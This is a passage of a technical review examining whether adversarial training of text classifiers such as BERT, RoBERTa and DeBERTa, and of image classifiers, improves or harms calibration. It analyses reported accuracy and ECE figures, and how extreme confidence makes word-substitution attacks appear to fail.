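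Park and colleagues measured only accuracy, but Kim and colleagues also measured calibration. They trained RoBERTa-large on SST-2 film reviews and found that average expected calibration error (ECE) over 11 test sets was 6.33 points with VAT-D, compared with 7.11 for the standard model. VAT-D raised accuracy on the adversarial sets from 66.30% to 70.37% but lowered clean accuracy from 96.29% to 95.83%. They don't report how much the VAT-D results varied across seeds. If its ECE varied as much as the standard model's (0.82 points), the improvement would be just over one standard error.

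Better accuracy could explain the whole improvement in ECE. Average accuracy over the 11 test sets rose by 1.4 points, which would lower an overconfident model's ECE by more than the observed 0.78 points even if its confidence stayed the same. The improvement could also come entirely from an 8.6-point fall in ECE on one test set, the TextFooler texts built against another RoBERTa. SMART and the one-step embedding shift both had larger falls there. Kim and colleagues don't report VAT-D's results for each dataset.

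Kim and colleagues also combined VAT-D with RoAST's restricted weight updates, which comes closest to a direct comparison between swapping words and shifting embeddings. ECE was 6.94 with word swaps and 5.45 with the embedding shift. The comparison is biased towards the embedding shift because they had chosen RoAST's settings for it and did not retune them for word swaps.

### RIFT

Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that adversarial training makes a pretrained model forget useful features of language. Their method, RIFT, builds on ASCC and searches the same mixtures of synonym embeddings, so its altered inputs are not real sentences. It minimises

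$$-\log p(y \mid x)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid \hat{x})\bigr)+\alpha\,L_{\text{info}}$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the mixture that changes the prediction most. The last term compares the model's features for $\hat{x}$ with those of a frozen copy of the pretrained model. It is low when they match the frozen copy's features for the same clean text better than its features for other texts with the same label. Neither of the last two terms sets a level of confidence. The RIFT paper reports accuracy under attack but no ECE.

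Kim and colleagues don't specify which perturbation their version of RIFT used. Their shared loss also trains the model to predict the true label for the altered copy, which the original RIFT loss does not. They tried consistency weights from 0.01 to 0.5, whereas the original used a weight ($\beta$) of 10 on IMDB and 5 on SNLI.

The accuracy figures suggest that their version of RIFT was much milder than the original. It lowered clean accuracy on MNLI by only 0.2 points and slightly raised it on SST-2. With the original RIFT, BERT's clean accuracy was 78.3% on IMDB and 80.4% on SNLI, about 14 and 9 points below what other studies report for standard BERT. The ECE results below may therefore not apply to RIFT at full strength. Values for groups of test sets are averages over datasets, and the last column includes the standard deviation over seeds.

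| Training data and method | Clean | Other sources | Adversarial sets | All sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, standard | 3.80 | 5.01 | 9.87 | 7.11 ± 0.82 |
| SST-2, RIFT | 4.40 | 6.87 | 7.31 | 6.85 ± 0.39 |
| MNLI, standard | 10.57 | 13.09 | 12.76 | 12.64 ± 0.79 |
| MNLI, RIFT | 12.49 | 13.17 | 14.00 | 13.46 ± 0.35 |

The overall improvement on SST-2 is about half a standard error, and the decline on MNLI is less than two standard errors. As with the embedding methods, the SST-2 improvement depends on the TextFooler texts built against RoBERTa, where RIFT lowered ECE from 19.73 to 11.13. Over the other ten sets, RIFT raised average ECE from 5.84 to 6.42.

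RIFT's ECE often rose on attacked texts even when its accuracy improved. On the SST-2 texts generated to attack BERT, accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.1%, but ECE doubled from 5.57 to 11.43. On the four MNLI sets made with TextFooler, accuracy rose by 6 to 14 points and ECE by 1.9 to 4.6. If an overconfident model gets more answers right at the same confidence, its ECE should fall, so the rise suggests underconfidence.

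The figures are consistent with this but don't prove it, because Kim and colleagues don't report mean confidence. Mean confidence can differ from accuracy by no more than the ECE. On one MNLI set built against RoBERTa, the standard model had 50.8% accuracy and an ECE of 6.80, so its mean confidence was at most 57.6%. RIFT had 65.1% accuracy and an ECE of 8.68, so its mean confidence was between 56.5% and 73.8%. Both models could therefore have had a mean confidence of about 57%, which would make RIFT about 8 points underconfident. On clean MNLI, RIFT's ECE exceeded its error rate by 2.2 points. Overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the error rate, so at least 2.2 points of RIFT's ECE must come from underconfidence, compared with at least 0.5 points for the standard model.

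### When the old label no longer fits

An attack searches for the substitution that most lowers the probability of the original label. Words that change the text's meaning rightly lower that probability, so the search tends to pick them whenever the synonym filter fails to exclude them.

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) studied four word-substitution attacks on BERT. They used human ratings of individual substitutions and a probabilistic analysis, and concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. However, a label can still be correct after the meaning changes. For example, VAT-D replaced "Polish" with "Warsaw" in a description of a musician and moved his birthday by four days, but the topic label still applied. Park and colleagues accept such errors in topic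 classification but warn that tasks that depend on facts would need another filter.

When Jin and colleagues had people label texts altered by TextFooler, 8% of the short film reviews and 15% of the SNLI examples got a different label from the original. If those labels really had changed, a model that gave the original label 100% confidence on every altered text would be overconfident by 8 and 15 percentage points. The effect may be smaller for A2T, because Yoo and Qi put strict constraints on its substitutions.

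Suppose a training set contains the sentence "The ending is surprisingly moving", labelled positive, and an attack replaces "moving" with "sentimental". If 60 of 100 readers would still call the altered sentence positive, the right probability for the positive label is 0.60. The table compares the cross-entropy loss under the original label with the average loss under the readers' labels.

| Probability of "positive" | Loss, original label | Average loss, readers' labels |
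|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

With the original hard label, the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more certain, so training pushes the model toward 99% confidence in an answer that only 60% of readers would give. The loss computed on the readers' labels is lowest at a predicted probability of 0.60, so a soft target of 0.60 would be correct.

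A consistency penalty doesn't solve the problem. If the model gives "moving" a 0.97 probability of being positive, the target for "sentimental" is also 0.97. VAT-D's sharpening would raise that target to at least 0.99.

However, hard labels don't always make the model too certain. The attack may also turn "The ending is surprisingly mawkish", labelled negative, into the same "sentimental" sentence. If the two original sentences contribute the same number of copies, the best probability for that sentence is 0.50, which is slightly too low. The model becomes too certain if most copies come from one class, or if other words in the text reveal which label to give. Long reviews usually contain plenty of such words, and a large encoder can probably learn to use them. None of these studies tested this directly by training one model on the original labels and another on readers' labels for the same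 altered texts.

Yoo and Qi provide indirect evidence that the choice of substitutes matters. Their method, A2T, takes substitutes from embeddings designed to separate synonyms from antonyms. A variant uses words that BERT predicts will fit the context, but these may change the text's meaning and make its label wrong. Training with A2T could improve accuracy on clean text and on text from other sources, while training with the variant tended to lower both. Wrong labels would explain the difference, but the accuracy results don't show whether the variant also made the model overconfident.

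Interval bound propagation applies the original label to every permitted combination of substitutes at once. In an example from Jia and colleagues, "best" can be replaced with "better" in a film review. The original label is probably still correct, although the praise is weaker. The bound on the loss can approach zero only if the model is nearly certain of the original label even for the least favourable combination. If some combinations are ambiguous, either the model is too certain about them or the bound stays higher.

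### Methods with no ECE results

Yoo and Qi evaluated A2T for robustness, accuracy, performance on data from other sources and interpretability, but did not report ECE. Jia and colleagues judged interval bound propagation by accuracy, and Li and colleagues did the same for training on adversarial texts computed in advance. The calibration comparisons by Kong and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues include none of these three methods.

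Adding ECE to the existing robustness tests would not show whether adversarial training improves calibration. Yoo and Qi tested BERT trained with A2T on 1,000 altered texts that a standard BERT had misclassified, and it classified over 70% of the IMDB and Yelp texts correctly. The standard model gets all of these texts wrong with at least 50% confidence, so its ECE is at least 50 points. The A2T model's ECE would be below 30 even if it gave every answer 100% confidence, so it would look better calibrated even if it were badly overconfident.

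### Augmentation in LM-TOAST

Chen, Wang and Ji (2023), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models both Task-solvers and Self-calibrators*, describe LM-TOAST, a method that includes what they call adversarial data augmentation. This augmentation replaces words with synonyms and inserts, swaps or deletes words at random. The edits are not chosen to raise the model's loss, so LM-TOAST is not adversarial training in the usual sense.

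LM-TOAST trains Google's T5 to classify a text and then to judge whether its own answer is true or false. It uses the probability of "true" as the model's confidence, instead of the probability of the chosen label. To collect examples of right and wrong answers, the method splits the training data in two, trains a model on each half and has it label the other half. It discards right answers until there are as many right as wrong. It then makes edited copies of the texts that were labeled wrongly and applies a consistency penalty between each copy and its original.

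On Amazon reviews, ordinary T5's mean confidence was 15.2 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones. LM-TOAST widened this gap to 42.5 points, or 37.9 without the edited texts. The edits therefore accounted for 4.6 points of the 27.3-point improvement. They added 6.6 and 2.5 points on two other sentiment datasets.

LM-TOAST also separated clean online comments from attacked ones more clearly than ordinary T5 did. Across five attacks, its mean confidence was 43 to 50 points lower on attacked comments than on clean ones, while T5's was 14 to 22 points lower. The study does not test how much the edited texts contributed to this result.

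Chen, Wang and Ji did not report ECE because they were mainly interested in relative confidence. A larger difference in confidence between right and wrong answers does not guarantee better calibration, and training on equal numbers of right and wrong answers may cause underconfidence. If a classifier is normally right 90% of the time, the odds of a right answer are 9 to 1, but in the balanced data they are 1 to 1. By Bayes' rule, a model that learned the balanced data exactly would divide the true odds by nine. It would give 50% confidence to answers that are right 90% of the time, and 92% to answers that are right 99% of the time.

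## Tests under attack and extreme confidence

Unlike Kim and colleagues, Raina and colleagues measured mean confidence directly, on clean and attacked text. In their experiments, two common kinds of adversarial training left DeBERTa slightly more overconfident than standard fine-tuning did. They also found that one setting of the optimiser pushes confidence to almost 100%. Such extreme confidence stops common attacks from working, so the model looks far more robust than it is.

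### Models, attacks and training methods

Raina and colleagues ran their main experiments with DeBERTa-base on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short film reviews with two labels. They repeated parts of these experiments with BERT and RoBERTa, and on AG News and a set of tweets with six emotion labels. Most results are averages over three seeds.

They compared standard fine-tuning against projected gradient descent (PGD) on the embeddings, FreeLB, ASCC, and training with extra texts altered by the DeepWordBug attack. PGD, FreeLB and ASCC took five steps of 0.03 from a random start of at most 0.05. The embedding shifts in PGD and FreeLB could therefore reach only about 0.2, although the stated radius was 1.

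All the main tests are direct attacks. They include TextFooler and PWWS, which replace words with synonyms; BAE, which uses BERT to generate replacements; and DeepWordBug, which misspells words.

### Overconfidence after ordinary adversarial training

The table gives accuracy, mean confidence and the signed gap (confidence minus accuracy) on clean reviews and under the PWWS attack. The gaps under attack are valid only if the reported accuracy and confidence were measured on the same texts.

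| Training | Clean accuracy | Clean confidence | Gap | PWWS accuracy | PWWS confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.96 | 97.08 | +8.1 | 20.42 | 86.04 | +65.6 |
| PGD | 88.24 | 97.56 | +9.3 | 26.70 | 87.25 | +60.6 |
| ASCC | 87.77 | 97.50 | +9.7 | 23.50 | 86.99 | +63.5 |

All three models are overconfident overall. On clean text, each model's expected calibration error (ECE) is at least the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy, and the error rates limit it to at most about 14 or 15 points. These ranges overlap, so the figures don't prove that adversarial training raised ECE.

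The gaps between confidence and accuracy widened mostly because accuracy fell. With PGD, accuracy fell by 0.7 points and confidence rose by 0.5, while with ASCC, accuracy fell by 1.2 and confidence rose by 0.4. The changes in confidence are about as large as the variation between seeds. Neither method produced the underconfidence that theory predicts when altered texts are too hard to fit. ASCC reduced clean accuracy far less here than in Dong and colleagues' IMDB experiments.

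Under PWWS, adversarial training narrowed the gap by 2 to 5 points because it raised accuracy, but it did not make the models less confident when fooled. Raina and colleagues report only accuracy for FreeLB, not confidence.

### How gradient normalisation raises confidence

The extreme confidence first appeared with a method called Danskin-descent training. Ordinary adversarial training uses only one worst-case version of each input, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) justifies with Danskin's theorem, although the theorem's conditions don't strictly hold for neural networks. Latorre and colleagues (2023) objected that several inputs can be equally bad, and that an update which helps with one may make another worse. Their method finds several such inputs, three in these experiments, and combines their gradients into a single direction:

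$$\gamma^* = -\frac{G\alpha^*}{\|G\alpha^*\|_2},\qquad \alpha^*=\arg\min_{\alpha}\|G\alpha\|_2^2$$

Each column of $G$ is the weight gradient for one set of altered inputs, and the entries of $\alpha$ are non-negative and sum to one. Dividing by $\|G\alpha^*\|_2$ normalises the gradient, so it has the same length at every update, however small the loss has become.

Raina and colleagues removed the normalisation from Danskin-descent training and added it to standard fine-tuning. They also tried gradient clipping, which shortens a gradient only when it exceeds a threshold.

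| Gradient | Standard, accuracy | Standard, confidence | Danskin, accuracy | Danskin, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 88.96 | 97.08 | 88.20 | 96.98 |
| Clipped | 88.94 | 97.02 | 88.28 | 97.16 |
| Normalised | 88.56 | 99.96 | 87.90 | 99.97 |

Normalisation raised confidence to nearly 100% with or without adversarial examples, so the extreme confidence comes from the optimiser step. Without normalisation, Danskin-descent training produced models about as confident as those from standard fine-tuning. The signed gap on clean text with normalisation was 11.4 points for standard fine-tuning and 12.1 for Danskin-descent training.

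The paper does not explain the effect in detail, but a simplified case suggests a reason. Suppose a two-label model gives every training text the same confidence $p$ and learns from one text at a time. Under cross-entropy, each right answer pushes confidence up with strength $1-p$, and each wrong answer pushes it down with strength $p$. With accuracy $a$, the pushes balance when

$$a(1-p)=(1-a)p,\qquad\text{that is, when } p=a$$

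At that point the model is calibrated on its training data. Normalisation makes every push on confidence equally strong, so if more than half the answers are right, the upward pushes outnumber the downward ones and confidence keeps rising. Raina and colleagues trained on batches of eight texts with an optimiser that also rescales its steps, which would change the size of the effect.

### Why the attacks fail

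PWWS, like TextFooler, ranks words by their effect on the probability of the correct label. Suppose the correct label's logit is 3.5 above the other label's, which gives a probability of 97.1%. Deleting one word cuts the gap to 3.0 and the probability to 95.3%, while deleting another cuts them to 2.5 and 92.4%. The attack starts with the second word because deleting it lowers the probability more.

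If all the logits are ten times larger, the leads are 35, 30 and 25. All three probabilities are so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to exactly 1. Both words now seem to have no effect, so the attack has no basis for choosing which one to replace.

To test this, Raina and colleagues changed only the temperature that divides the standard model's logits. A very low temperature raised the model's mean confidence to 99.98% and its accuracy under TextFooler from 17.82% to 54.35%, although its answer to any given text did not change. The new rankings of words by importance had an average correlation of only 0.28 to 0.29 with the original ones. On a two-label task, exact arithmetic would have left the rankings unchanged, so rounding probably caused the difference.

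Extreme underconfidence has a similar effect. A very high temperature lowered mean confidence to 50.00007%, about a dozen 32-bit floating-point rounding steps above one half. Accuracy rose by 3 points under TextFooler and by 12 under DeepWordBug. On AG News, which has four labels, the same rescaling raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.63% to 59.17%. This underconfidence came from deliberately rescaling a standard model, so it is not evidence that adversarial training makes models underconfident.

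### Rescaling the model before the attack

An evaluator can restore the signal by fitting a temperature on clean held-out text, attacking the rescaled copy, and then running the altered texts through the original model. Temperature scaling doesn't change the model's predictions, so any text that fools the copy also fools the original. The evaluator needs the logits, because differences in confidence can't be recovered from probabilities already rounded to 1.

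The table gives accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes when the attack used the model's own probabilities and when it used the rescaled ones.

| Model | TextFooler, own | TextFooler, rescaled | DeepWordBug, own | DeepWordBug, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.82 | 17.80 | 20.11 | 20.05 |
| PGD | 19.92 | 19.90 | 26.05 | 26.10 |
| FreeLB | 19.51 | 19.50 | 24.52 | 24.54 |
| ASCC | 15.13 | 15.10 | 26.80 | 26.75 |
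| Standard, low temperature | 54.35 | 17.82 | 65.60 | 21.64 |
| Standard, normalised | 47.22 | 18.79 | 59.10 | 21.11 |
| PGD, normalised | 58.02 | 17.73 | 67.02 | 25.74 |
| Danskin descent, normalised | 56.54 | 18.36 | 66.73 | 22.89 |

Danskin-descent training seemed to triple accuracy under TextFooler, but rescaling removed nearly all of the gain. The small gains from PGD and FreeLB without normalisation remained after rescaling, so a mean confidence of 97% does not seem high enough to disrupt the attacks. For this comparison, Raina and colleagues report rescaled results only for DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes. The same test would be useful on AG News, where accuracy under TextFooler was 88.08% with Danskin-descent training and 31.63% with standard fine-tuning.

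Some of the benefit of Danskin-descent training remained after rescaling when the search for altered training inputs was longer. Rescaling lowered accuracy under PWWS from 61.07% to 23.08% with three search steps, but only from 40.06% to 31.21% with seven, compared with 20.42% for the standard model. Harder training inputs may have kept the model from becoming as confident, but the paper gives no confidence figures for these runs. The result before rescaling also varied by 12 points between seeds.

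The results also depend on the rescaling method. Fitting a temperature on clean text did not work for the deliberately underconfident model, whose accuracy under TextFooler stayed near 22%. Raina and colleagues then searched for the temperature that made DeepWordBug most effective on held-out text, and this lowered accuracy to the standard model's 17.82%. That search is slower because it repeats the attack at each temperature. Platt scaling, which fits more parameters, was unreliable. For Danskin-descent training, it gave an accuracy of 38.77% under TextFooler, with a standard deviation of 32 points.

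Transferred attacks are an alternative that doesn't depend on the tested model's confidence. Texts that fooled the standard model also lowered the accuracy of the Danskin-descent model, but less than a direct attack on the rescaled model did.

### Calibration measured under attack

Failed attacks also distort calibration results by making an overconfident model look better calibrated than it is. Under PWWS, the Danskin-descent model had a mean confidence of 99.91% and an accuracy of 61.07%, a gap of 39 points, compared with 66 points for the less overconfident standard model. When the attack used rescaled probabilities, the Danskin-descent model's accuracy fell to 23.08%. If its confidence without rescaling stays near 99.9% on those texts, its gap is about 77 points, which is larger than the standard model's.

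A study that compares ECE under direct attack should therefore fit a temperature to each model before generating the adversarial texts. Otherwise, a model can get a lower ECE because its extreme confidence blocked the attack.

Raina and colleagues also measured confidence after fitting a temperature on clean text. The standard model, which had been sharpened and then rescaled, had an average confidence of 90.36% on clean reviews and 75.88% under PWWS. The Danskin-descent model averaged 90.13% and 87.54%. Their accuracies under attack were 20.45% and 23.08%, so confidence exceeded accuracy by about 55 points for the standard model and 64 for the Danskin-descent model. This suggests that Danskin-descent training made the model more overconfident under attack, and that a temperature fitted on clean text did not correct this. However, this is only one comparison, and the ECE figures published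 with it can't be right.

The paper reports an ECE of 48.82 points for the standard model, but the model's clean accuracy and confidence imply an ECE of at most about 14. It reports 51.31 for the sharpened model, but that model's confidence of 99.98% and accuracy of 88.96% imply an ECE very close to 11. The reported figures don't fit the PWWS texts either, because the standard model's gap between confidence and accuracy on those texts is 65.6 points, and ECE can't be smaller than that gap.

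The error may have come from code that compared confidence with something other than accuracy. The reported ECE is 47.5 to 48.7 points below mean confidence for the standard model, and for the sharpened and Danskin-descent models before and after rescaling. That would happen if the code had used a quantity close to one half, such as the share of texts with one particular label. The suspiciously high ECEs that Bihani and Rayz reported on a similar film-review task could have the same cause. The signed gaps are safer evidence because they are calculated from only mean confidence and accuracy.

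### Training at a high temperature

Raina and colleagues also tried dividing the logits by a large temperature during training. This makes the probabilities nearly even, so the model has to learn much larger logits to lower its loss. Removing the temperature after training then makes the model extremely confident. DeBERTa trained at a temperature of 200 was 56.62% accurate under the TextFooler attack, but only 26.83% after rescaling the logits.

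That is still 8 points better than standard training with normalised gradients. The table lists accuracies after rescaling for ordinary training and for training at a temperature of 200.

| Training | Clean, ordinary | Clean, 200 | TextFooler, ordinary | TextFooler, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.56 | 87.55 | 18.79 | 26.83 |
| PGD | 88.59 | 87.77 | 17.73 | 24.55 |
| FreeLB | 88.74 | 88.02 | 19.51 | 25.17 |
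| ASCC | 87.77 | 86.36 | 15.13 | 27.36 |

All these runs are supposed to use gradient normalisation, which Raina and colleagues added to protect clean accuracy. Standard training at 200 lost about 1 point of clean accuracy with normalisation and 3.8 points without it. The ordinary results for FreeLB and ASCC match those published for training without normalisation, so those two comparisons may mix runs with and without normalisation.

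Standard training at a high temperature did better under TextFooler than any of the adversarial methods at the ordinary temperature. Longer training doesn't explain the gain, because doubling the number of epochs at the ordinary temperature left accuracy under TextFooler at 18.76%. Raina and colleagues suggest that larger differences between logits put texts further from the decision boundary. But multiplying every logit by a constant doesn't move the boundary, so the training must also have changed how much word substitutions affect the logits relative to the logits' size.

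The benefit varied by dataset. For the emotion labels, a temperature of 200 raised accuracy under TextFooler from 6.53% to 11.82%, but clean accuracy fell by 7 percentage points. On the full AG News training set, a temperature of 20 lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 29.46% to 23.50%. On a subset of 10,000 texts, the same temperature raised it from 32.33% to 38.33%.

### Later tests

*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025), a benchmark covering four encoders and six datasets, is the closest later work to a replication. On the same film reviews, DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler was 9.94% with standard fine-tuning, 5.35% with PGD, 8.63% with FreeLB and 17.45% with label smoothing. Training at a temperature of 10 raised accuracy under attack to 47.84% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4 points.

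Much of that gain may be illusory. At the same training temperature, Raina and colleagues found that the gain was only 4.4 points after rescaling. Wang and Lin describe no rescaling before their attacks and report neither confidence nor ECE. They credit the method with softening the model's predictions, but the predictions are softer only if developers keep the training temperature when they run the model. When they tested another encoder, BGE-M3, TextFooler made an average of 171 queries per film review instead of 94. The model may have been harder to fool, or the attack may have been searching without a useful signal.

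The effect also appears in image classifiers. In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification and Adversarial Robustness*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) trained one at a temperature of 100 and attacked it with the temperature removed. Accuracy rose from 0% to 94.29% under a PGD attack, but only from 19.19% to 37.32% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. They acknowledge that the training does not protect against targeted attacks, which push the model towards a chosen wrong label.

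Vanishing gradients would explain that weakness. An untargeted attack follows the gradient of the loss on the correct label, and this gradient is almost zero when the model is nearly certain of that label. A targeted attack instead follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss on a wrong label to raise that label's probability. Because the probability starts near zero, the gradient remains large.

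## Reports of underconfidence and the evidence from image classifiers

Some papers on image classifiers describe adversarially trained models as underconfident, whereas Raina and colleagues found that DeBERTa stayed slightly overconfident. In a few of the image studies, confidence fell below accuracy on clean images. Others show only that adversarially trained models are less confident than conventional ones, and a less confident model can still be overconfident.

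*Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) compares a conventional classifier, an adversarially trained one and the paper's own variant on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It explicitly reports that, on clean images, the conventional classifier was overconfident and the adversarially trained one underconfident. Under an attack that could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, the conventional classifier had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 49.63 points, while the adversarially trained one gave few overconfident answers.

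The evidence for underconfidence is one reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence in 20 bins. The text doesn't give the size of the gap between the two. The paper describes the bins as based on confidence in "the target class". If that means the true label instead of the predicted one, the diagram would make any model look less confident than it is.

### Less overconfident or underconfident

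*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) is the largest comparison. It compared 71 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with conventionally trained networks of the same architectures. Most were CIFAR-10 models, and the rest used CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. The adversarially trained models were consistently less overconfident than the conventional ones, even on clean images.

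In this study, "overconfidence" means the mean confidence on wrong answers, so any general drop in confidence lowers it. Suppose a conventional model is right 95% of the time, with a mean confidence of 99% on right answers and 85% on wrong ones. Its overall mean confidence is 98.3%, so it is 3.3 points overconfident. The table compares it with two hypothetical robust models that are right 85% of the time.

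| Model | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Mean confidence | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 99% | 85% | 98.3% | +3.3 |
| Robust, first case | 90% | 70% | 87.0% | +2.0 |
| Robust, second case | 75% | 45% | 70.5% | −14.5 |

Both robust models count as less overconfident by the study's measure, but only the second is underconfident overall. The results therefore don't show whether confidence fell below accuracy on clean images. Grabinski and colleagues say that adversarially trained models are not always better calibrated, especially on clean data.

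Their ECE figures don't settle the question either. On clean CIFAR-10 images, they report a mean ECE of 0.67 for the conventional models and 0.19 for the robust ones. The conventional models were right about 95% of the time, so overconfidence could add at most about 0.05 to an ordinary ECE. The other 0.62 would have to come from underconfidence, which conflicts with these models' high confidence in nearly all their answers. The figures may be the error in the worst bin rather than the average over bins, since the paper's general formula covers both.

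The robust and conventional models also differ in ways other than adversarial training. Some robust models had training data that their conventional counterparts lacked. Two of the robust models had unusually low confidence, but so did their conventional counterparts, which suggests that the architecture was the cause. One architecture normalises the network's features and output weights, and the other combines three networks.

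### Clean images in a direct comparison

Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, give the clearest numbers for clean images. They used projected gradient descent (PGD) to train one network on CIFAR-10 from scratch and to fine-tune another on ImageNet. They then attacked each network to change its confidence but not its answers. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet. The table gives ECE in percentage points, computed with equal numbers of predictions in each bin.

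| Model | No attack | Confidence raised | Confidence lowered | True label made less probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 3.06 | 5.19 | 11.87 | 18.79 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 20.69 | 11.92 | 25.59 | 23.51 |
| ImageNet, standard | 3.70 | 23.72 | 25.17 | 47.23 |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 9.03 | 0.91 | 13.54 | 11.62 |

Adversarial training raised ECE by 17.6 points on clean CIFAR-10 images and 5.3 points on clean ImageNet images. Attacks that raised the adversarially trained models' confidence improved their calibration, and attacks that lowered it made calibration worse, as one would expect of underconfident models.

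The ImageNet results nearly prove that the adversarially trained model was underconfident on clean images. ECE is never smaller than mean confidence minus accuracy, so after the attack that raised confidence, the model's mean confidence was at most 0.91 points above its accuracy. The attack didn't change accuracy, and confidence was lower before it, so the gap on clean images was also at most 0.91 points. Since the ECE on those images was 9.03, at least 4.1 points of it must have come from underconfidence, and probably almost all of it did. The same reasoning gives at least 4.4 points on CIFAR-10, although more of the ECE there could have come from overconfidence in other predictions.

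Adversarial training still protected calibration on ImageNet. The attack on the true label's probability raised the standard model's ECE from 3.70 to 47.23 points, but raised the adversarially trained model's by only 2.6 points. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained model had the higher ECE both without an attack and under every attack in the table.

### Corrupted images and the size of the perturbation

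Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, studied images with noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage. They trained small residual networks from scratch and chose the perturbation radius that gave the highest accuracy on corrupted images. For CIFAR-10, that radius was 1/255 per pixel, an eighth of the usual one. The table gives accuracy and ECE for this kind of training. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

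| Training | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Corrupted ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 95.1 | 74.6 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 93.3 | 82.7 | 10.8 |
| ImageNet-100, standard | 86.6 | 47.5 | 10.0 |
| ImageNet-100, adversarial | 86.5 | 47.7 | 12.4 |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by 8.1 points, which is more than enough to explain the fall in ECE without any drop in confidence. If both models were overconfident at every confidence level, mean confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, which is 91.2% for the standard model and 93.5% for the adversarially trained one. On ImageNet-100, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose, so by the same calculation adversarial training made the model about 2.4 to 2.6 points more confident. A variant that limited the total length of the perturbation did slightly better on both datasets, with ECEs of 10.5 and 9.4 points.

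Temperature scaling lowered the CIFAR-10 figures to 11.3 points for standard training and 6.7 for adversarial training. The gap between them shrank only from 5.8 to 4.6 points, so logit size was not its main cause. Kireev and colleagues fitted each temperature on clean images, and the adversarially trained model's temperature also reduced its error on corrupted images. The most likely explanation is that this model was overconfident on both kinds of image and needed a temperature above 1. Underconfidence on both could produce the same pattern, but it seems implausible at such a small radius. The study's results on corrupted images don't directly show whether the model's confidence on clean images fell below its accuracy.

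ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images tended to fall as the training radius grew, with and without temperature scaling. At the usual radius of 8/255, accuracy on these images was 73.8%, slightly below the standard model's, so higher accuracy can't explain the lower ECE there, and confidence had probably fallen. Kireev and colleagues call the trend expected because a classifier that gives every class the same probability is perfectly calibrated, but that is true only if its accuracy also falls to chance. A ten-class model that was right 74% of the time with 10% confidence would be underconfident by 64 percentage points. The trend is evidence that larger radii lower confidence, but it doesn't show at what radius a model becomes underconfident on clean images.

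Other training methods calibrated the models better on the same corrupted images. Models trained with AugMix, which blends several random alterations of each image, had an ECE of 6.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.5 on ImageNet-100 without adversarial training. Adding a perturbation of the network's internal features to AugMix reduced these to 4.5 and 4.7.

### Inputs that are easy to attack

Conventional models tend to be most overconfident on the inputs that are easiest to attack. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured the smallest perturbation that would change a model's answer to each clean test image. They sorted the images by the size of this perturbation into ten equal groups and compared confidence with accuracy in each. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, mean confidence exceeded accuracy in every group.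 The gap was generally largest for the most easily attacked images and close to zero for the hardest to attack. ImageNet was a partial exception, because its most easily attacked images were relatively well calibrated.

All three models had ordinary training, so the study is not evidence of underconfidence after adversarial training. It does suggest that a moderate amount of adversarial training could help calibration, because the label-smoothing effect that Ledda and colleagues derived is strongest on easily attacked inputs, where a conventionally trained model is usually overconfident.

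Qin and colleagues built a method on this idea without training on attacked images. It gives each group of training images its own softened label and updates the label after every epoch:

$$\tilde p_r \leftarrow \tilde p_r-\alpha\,(\mathrm{conf}_r-\mathrm{acc}_r)$$

Here $\tilde p_r$ is the target probability of the true class in group $r$, and $\alpha$ is a step size. The confidence and accuracy come from held-out images that are equally easy to attack. The target falls if the model is overconfident on those images and rises if it is underconfident. On CIFAR-10, this method reduced ECE from 2.49 to 0.64 points, compared with 1.07 for ordinary label smoothing and 0.80 for temperature scaling. On CIFAR-100, it reduced ECE from 6.11 to 2.27, compared with 2.76 for label smoothing and 4.26 for temperature scaling.

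Standard adversarial training keeps the perturbation radius the same even after a model's confidence has dropped below its accuracy, so a radius that would fix one model's overconfidence may leave another underconfident.

### Attacks that produce underconfidence

Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, reverse the usual aim of an attack. They look for a small change to an image that keeps the answer correct but makes the model as unsure as possible. With $K$ classes, the attack minimises

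$$-\log y_G-\lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log y_k$$

where $y_k$ is the probability of class $k$ and $G$ is the true class. The first term keeps the true class probable, and the second pulls all the probabilities together. The minimum is at

$$y_G=\frac{1+\lambda/K}{1+\lambda}$$

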